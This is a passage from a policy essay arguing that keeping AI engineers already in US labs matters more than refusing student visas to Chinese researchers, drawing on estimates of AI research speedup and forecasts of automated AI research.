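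If researchers in China had no similar help, even a speedup of 2.6 would make the 87 worth 226 of China's researchers. The value of *k* needed to justify refusal, counting both countries equally, would then rise from about 11 to 25. That is an upper estimate for this speedup, because Chinese companies have capable models too and 40 of the 87 are professors without access to a laboratory's unreleased systems. But a researcher who leaves Anthropic also loses access to its internal models, and with it whatever part of the speedup a Chinese employer cannot match.

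AI assistance may also make a single piece of knowledge more valuable. A returnee who would once have needed a team to rebuild a method could describe it to AI agents and have them write much of the code. Theft becomes more dangerous too, because a stolen model that can do research would give a rival some of the workforce as well as the product. Both changes are reasons to spend more on laboratory security, and refusing student visas does little to improve it.

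Faster progress also makes a returnee's knowledge go out of date sooner, so a short delay denies a rival more and each departure does less lasting harm. But visa policy takes years to have an effect, since a doctoral student admitted to the United States in 2027 will probably graduate in 2032 or later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and may come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. If Todd is even roughly right, admitting or refusing that student will have little effect on who builds the best models, while chips and the security of existing systems will matter far more. If he is wrong by a decade, students admitted in 2027 will be in mid-career while the work still needs people.

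Engineers who already work in leading laboratories matter under either forecast, so keeping them is the safer investment. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic began to report the share of its AI research that AI performs. If other laboratories published the same measure, officials could see whether researchers were becoming more or less important before deciding whom to admit.
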